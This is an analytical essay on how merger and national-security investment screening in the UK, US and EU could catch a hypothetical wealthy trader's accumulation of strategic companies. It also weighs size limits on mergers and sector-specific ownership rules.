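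Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports that the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before. It called in 60 deals for closer examination, six of which nobody had notified. It issued nine final orders, eight imposing conditions and one blocking a purchase.

Investors associated with the UK accounted for 72% of accepted notifications and five of the nine orders. Those figures overstate how many buyers were purely British, because the government can count one deal under several countries, for instance when a foreign group buys through a British subsidiary. But domestic buyers do receive orders. In 2022 the government imposed conditions on the purchase of Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services, by Epiris, a London private-equity firm.

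If the trader's targets were British, the trader would probably need approval to buy 49% of the chip packager. The grid purchase might need approval too, depending on whether the company's work fits the detailed definition of the energy sector. The government could call in the drone deal because the Act covers know-how, but it could call in the 9% telecoms stake only if the stake gave the trader material influence.

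The twelve water-software companies are outside the sectors that require notification, so officials would have to find out about those purchases themselves. According to Dechert, the government plans to add a water sector and to give semiconductors and critical minerals their own sectors. The wording will determine whether the water sector covers companies that only sell software to utilities. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government also plans to require fewer notifications for AI and more for data centres.

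#### What the screen costs

The great majority of buyers get approval without conditions, but they have to wait. In the median case, officials took 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification and 29 more to clear it or call it in, so a buyer can expect to wait about eight weeks. Deals that ended in a final order took a median of 97 working days after the call-in. Norton Rose Fulbright reports concern that the regime is too broad and that reviews start late.

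The American economy is roughly eight times the size of the British one, so a similar screen in the United States might bring in about 10,000 notifications a year, compared with some 2,000 under the HSR Act. Most would come from buyers who posed no danger.

#### What power the screen gives a minister

The Act doesn't define national security, and a minister makes the final decision. Under the government's published policy, officials consider the target, the degree of control and the buyer, including the buyer's technological capabilities. A minister could therefore take the trader's AI into account, whereas an American antitrust agency could do so only by showing an effect on competition.

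The same freedom would let a minister favour a friend or punish a critic. Dechert complains that the annual report does not explain which security concerns led to particular call-ins. Buyers can challenge decisions in court, but judges defer heavily to ministers on security. In 2024 the High Court upheld an order requiring LetterOne, an investment group with Russian founders, to sell the broadband company Upp.

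Ministers may also be too lenient. In a foreword to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025), the minister in charge calls economic growth and better living standards "the number one mission of this Government". Ministers with that priority would find it hard to turn away a rich buyer who promised to invest in a struggling factory.

Italy shows the danger of political use more clearly. Its security-screening law also covers domestic buyers in some sectors. In April 2025 the government imposed conditions on UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM, another Italian bank. The press had widely reported that the government preferred a different merger for Banco BPM. In mid-July the European Commission reached a preliminary view that the measure broke EU law, but UniCredit withdrew its bid about a week later.

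### What the American agencies asked in March 2026

The FTC and the DOJ have so far proposed nothing as broad as the British Act, but they have considered changing what the HSR rules cover and what filers must disclose. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* followed the court ruling that cancelled the expanded form, and the agencies took comments until 26 May. Several topics in the request are relevant to the trader's purchases.

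| Topic | What the agencies are considering | Likely effect on the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Acqui-hires and non-exclusive licences | Changing the form and the rules to cover them | The drone deal might need a filing |
| Convertible securities | Closing a route by which parties complete a deal before they file | None, unless the trader adopted this structure |
| Investment exemption | Stating that investors lose it if they use their shares to influence decisions on such things as prices or output | A clearer limit on what the trader may do with the telecoms stake |
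| Defence | Asking about contracts with, and sales to, the US government even when the parties don't compete | Possibly more detail in the grid filing |
| Foreign ownership | Asking about CFIUS obligations and sovereign wealth funds | None |

A rule on acqui-hires would make the most difference. The agencies wrote that some of these deals leave the start-up "intact but not competitively viable". A workable rule would have to specify how many people a buyer can hire before it must file. The agencies could use a quarter of non-sales staff, the share the FTC used to define a "hiring event" in its study of five technology companies. A rule that combined that share with a payment above the HSR threshold would cover Nvidia's deal with Groq, but might not cover a deal like Google's with Character.AI, in which 30 employees moved. Any fixed share would also tempt buyers to hire just under it.

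The agencies worry that a competitor may already be gone by the time a buyer of convertible securities converts them and files notice. A rule requiring notice at purchase would let the agencies act earlier. It would also burden ordinary start-up investors, who often buy convertible preferred stock, unless the FTC limited the rule to purchases that in effect transfer the business.

The question about defence contracts is the closest the request comes to treating a target's strategic importance as a reason for scrutiny. The agencies already ask filers who use the expanded form about defence contracts where the two sides compete. They are considering asking all filers, and a 2023 law may already require some to send a copy of their filing to the Pentagon. This would at least put the trader's grid purchase in front of officials responsible for security of supply, though they still wouldn't hear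 about the drone deal unless someone filed.

The FTC would have trouble defending these questions in court, because the HSR Act limits it to information that helps decide whether a deal may break the antitrust laws. If a question mainly helps the Pentagon or CFIUS, a judge who weighed costs and benefits as Jeremy Kernodle did could reject it. The agencies seem aware of the problem, since they asked the public for examples of harmful deals that had escaped closer review under the old form, evidence that the FTC's lawyers could not give Kernodle. They also asked filers to estimate the hours and cost of several possible additions.

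Businesses will probably object on the same grounds as the lawsuit over the expanded form, since every filer would pay for information that is useful in only a few cases. According to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*, more information always helps the agencies, but the question is which information improves screening enough to justify demanding it from everyone. The FTC had still not proposed a rule when that article appeared in November.

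The request contains one example of officials examining a type of buyer and its accumulated purchases. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the agencies to review substantial acquisitions of single-family homes by large institutional investors, including "series of acquisitions". The agencies are therefore asking whether to remove the HSR exemptions for property. But the order directs them to look for harm in local housing markets, so it wouldn't cover the trader's unrelated purchases even if they were houses in fifty cities.

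None of the 24 questions asks about a buyer's holdings in unrelated industries. Those that mention AI concern its use in preparing paperwork.

### Calling in small deals

Several European countries have given their competition authorities call-in powers, which let them require companies to notify deals that fall below the normal thresholds. Italy's authority used its power in 2024 on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers share AI chips among many tasks. Italy referred the case to the European Commission, which approved the purchase that December. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

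U.S. agencies can already investigate and challenge unreported deals, so a call-in power would add the ability to stop the parties from closing during the investigation. That would have been valuable when Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, but less useful against the trader's water-software purchases, because officials must hear about a deal before they can call it in.

The main burden on ordinary companies would be uncertainty, because the seller of a $50 million business couldn't be sure the sale was final until the period for a call-in had passed. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by setting a short deadline and limiting the call-in power to deals where the agencies had specific evidence of harm. Without such limits, officials could delay almost any purchase, and a president who can dismiss those officials could use delay alone to pressure a buyer.

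### Counting the whole price, and earlier purchases

Germany, Austria, South Korea and India have added tests based on a deal's value because tests based on sales miss young companies. The American threshold is already based on value, so copying those laws would change little. Germany's review of the Inflection deal suggests a more useful change, which is to count everything the buyer pays. If the HSR rules counted payments for hiring waivers and non-exclusive licences when most of a company's key staff also moved, the trader would have to report the $800 million drone deal.

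That would reveal the drone deal but not the purchases of the water-software companies, which the trader bought for $100 million each. To catch those, the law would have to add up purchases from different sellers. Australia's merger regime, which became mandatory in January 2026, does this. When it applies its sales thresholds, it can combine a buyer's purchases over the previous three years if the targets supply the same or substitutable products.

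Under an American version using the HSR thresholds, the trader's second purchase would bring the total to $200 million and the sixth to $600 million, which is reportable regardless of the parties' size. If each company had 5% of the market, the agencies would learn of the purchases before the seventh, the first they would presume harmful.

The cost per deal would be modest. The filing fee for a $100 million purchase is $35,000, and the government estimates that preparing the older form costs the two sides about $43,000 combined, for a total of less than 0.1% of the price. The burden would fall mostly on companies that regularly buy small competitors, such as chains of dental practices, and Wollmann's research suggests these buyers deserve more attention. Officials would gain little new discretion, because the same calculation would apply to every buyer.

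Congress could go further and add up purchases across all industries. The agencies would then see the trader's whole pattern of purchases, but nearly every small deal by a large private-equity firm would also require a filing. The agencies still could not act on the pattern unless Congress also changed Section 7.

### Europe's new merger guidelines

The European Commission is changing how it judges mergers without changing the law itself. It published draft guidelines in April 2026 and was due to adopt the final text in the week after 5 December, according to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*. The draft, *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), states that merger control helps with "maintaining a balance of power that is essential to democratic societies". An official who wanted to stop an owner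 from accumulating strategic companies might hope to rely on that sentence.

The detailed tests offer much less support. Under the draft, a merger can entrench a dominant position only if one of the companies is already dominant, the assets it gains relate to its core market, and rivals need those assets to compete. The Commission adds that assets with no plausible connection to the core market can't credibly reinforce a company's position there. The trader doesn't dominate any market when it buys the grid company, and water software has no plausible connection to drones.

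European courts have accepted this theory against a dominant buyer. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking, which had 60% to 70% of online hotel bookings through travel agencies, from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli. The two didn't compete directly, but the court accepted that a deal can be unlawful if it "consolidates and perpetuates" an already low level of competition, as Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* explains. This ruling would pose a greater risk to Microsoft or Google than to the trader.

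The draft guidelines would make the Commission less likely to object to some buyers from outside the market. *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (Baeten, Batchelor and colleagues, 2026) describes an "innovation shield", under which the Commission will not, in principle, object to purchases of small innovators and start-ups if the buyer and the target are not active in the same or closely related markets. The shield excludes large platforms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, but a private trader buying a European drone start-up could well qualify. So the draft does take account of the buyer, but mainly by being stricter with visible incumbents.

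The Commission would also give more weight to the benefits of scale, investment and secure supply. Supporters hope this will help European companies compete with American and Chinese ones. The change would also leave officials more room to choose which large companies may combine. Bernd Meyring of the law firm Linklaters said courts have very limited control over how officials weigh such benefits against harm, according to the Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Andreas Mundt, the president of the German competition authority, called the draft "the product of much political influence" at a June conference covered by MLex (2026).

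The EU leaves security largely to its member states, which can block a merger to protect interests such as public security or media plurality. In a media-plurality review, officials consider how many different people control the news, which is much closer to the concern about the trader than a price test is. The Commission has also accepted water supply as a legitimate interest. A government that intervenes must prove that it is pursuing the stated interest and that its measures go no further than necessary, and the Commission has found violations in five cases since 1999. An American president who blocks a foreign purchase faces no comparable outside check.

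### Limits based on size alone

After the courts rejected most of the cases against the conglomerates of the 1960s, some members of Congress tried to limit large mergers regardless of their effect on competition. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the best-known bill, S. 600, in 1979. Members of Congress have proposed similar limits since 2021, but none of these bills has become law.

| Bill | Main limit based on size | Would it affect the trader? |
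|---|---|---|
| S. 600 (Kennedy, 1979) | No merger between two companies that each have over $2 billion in sales or assets; above $350 million each, only with proof of benefits or an offsetting sale of businesses | Possibly, for the grid company |
| Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act (Hawley, 2021) | No acquisitions by companies with a market value above $100 billion | No |
| Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act (Klobuchar, 2021) | The parties must prove that a deal is harmless if it exceeds $5 billion, or if it exceeds $50 million and the buyer is worth over $100 billion | No |
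| Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act (Warren, 2022) | No deals above $5 billion | No |

Josh Hawley's bill would bar Microsoft, Google and Anthropic from buying any company, however small. Elizabeth Warren's would have stopped SpaceX from buying Cursor for $60 billion. But the trader would pass every test written since 2021, because a $30 billion private fortune is below the limit for buyers and no single purchase costs more than $2 billion. To cover the trader, a size limit would have to count an individual's total wealth or the combined value of all their purchases.

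The case for such limits is that they respond directly to the fear of concentrated power, and that anyone can check whether a deal exceeds a fixed amount, which would leave officials little opportunity to favour a friend. Each exception weakens that advantage. Under S. 600, someone would have had to decide whether a merger between two medium-sized companies brought enough benefit, and a later Congress would face constant pressure to add exemptions for defence, failing companies or national champions.

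A limit on big deals could do a lot of harm. It would block purchases that lower prices as well as those that raise them, and founders would lose many of the buyers who can afford their companies. A fixed dollar threshold would also catch more deals every year. Nearly a third of the deals reported in fiscal 2025 were worth over $1 billion, compared with about 13% in 2016 to 2019, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. And a company that couldn't acquire firms in an industry could still build factories there, so if its AI were good enough, a ban on acquisitions might only delay its entry.

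### Is antitrust the wrong tool?

Some people who worry about private power still think antitrust agencies shouldn't be the ones to limit it. Merger law applies only when somebody buys something, so it does nothing about an owner who became powerful by building companies or lobbying officials. FTC and DOJ staff know how to estimate a merger's effect on prices, but they have no special knowledge of how much influence one citizen should have. If they tried to decide that, their ordinary cases would start to look political too.

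On this view, Congress should deal with each danger separately. It can use campaign-finance law to limit the influence of money on elections, taxes to limit the size of fortunes, and ownership rules for strategic sectors. Congress has written such ownership rules before. In the early 1930s, a handful of holding companies controlled most of the country's privately owned electricity supply. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which broke up the groups and generally confined each to a single connected system. It repealed the law in 2005, partly to encourage investment.

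Federal regulators still review the buyer in banking. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone who wants control of a bank must notify a federal regulator, which can refuse because of the buyer's finances, competence, experience or integrity. The law applies to Americans as well as foreigners. Another law generally stops a bank from buying one in another state if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. So American law already provides for reviewing buyers and limiting acquisitions by size in an industry where a bad owner can do wide damage.

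Congress could apply the same approach to suppliers of critical software for water systems and electricity grids. The trader would then have to satisfy a regulator that understands those systems, while someone buying a chain of bakeries would not have to file. It would be hard to decide which suppliers are critical before anyone has bought them, and a careful buyer would target companies just outside the definition. A regulator that works closely with an industry may also come to share its interests.

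Supporters of a broader merger law can answer that sector regulators see only their own sectors. An energy regulator might approve the grid purchase and a water regulator the software, each for good reasons, without either considering that the same person was buying both. Merger review is the one procedure in which federal officials routinely learn who is buying companies across the economy. Even without new power to block deals, the agencies could tell other regulators what they learned, though Congress would have to loosen the HSR Act's confidentiality rules first.

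Broader review would also need protection against a government that misuses it. State attorneys general provide some, at least when the federal government is too lenient. Mondaq's *US M&A Activity* reports that in 2026 several states and DIRECTV obtained an injunction that kept the broadcasters Nexstar and TEGNA from combining their operations, although the DOJ had not challenged the merger and the Federal Communications Commission had approved it. But the states relied on antitrust law, so they needed evidence of harm to competition. They also have no equivalent way to help a buyer whom federal officials block out of spite.

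An easier step would be for public water utilities to require every bidder for a contract to name its ultimate owner, as federal agencies have long asked of their own contractors. This would need no power to block acquisitions. A utility comparing four bids for dam-control software would then see that three came from the trader's companies, and could look for another supplier or complain to the FTC.
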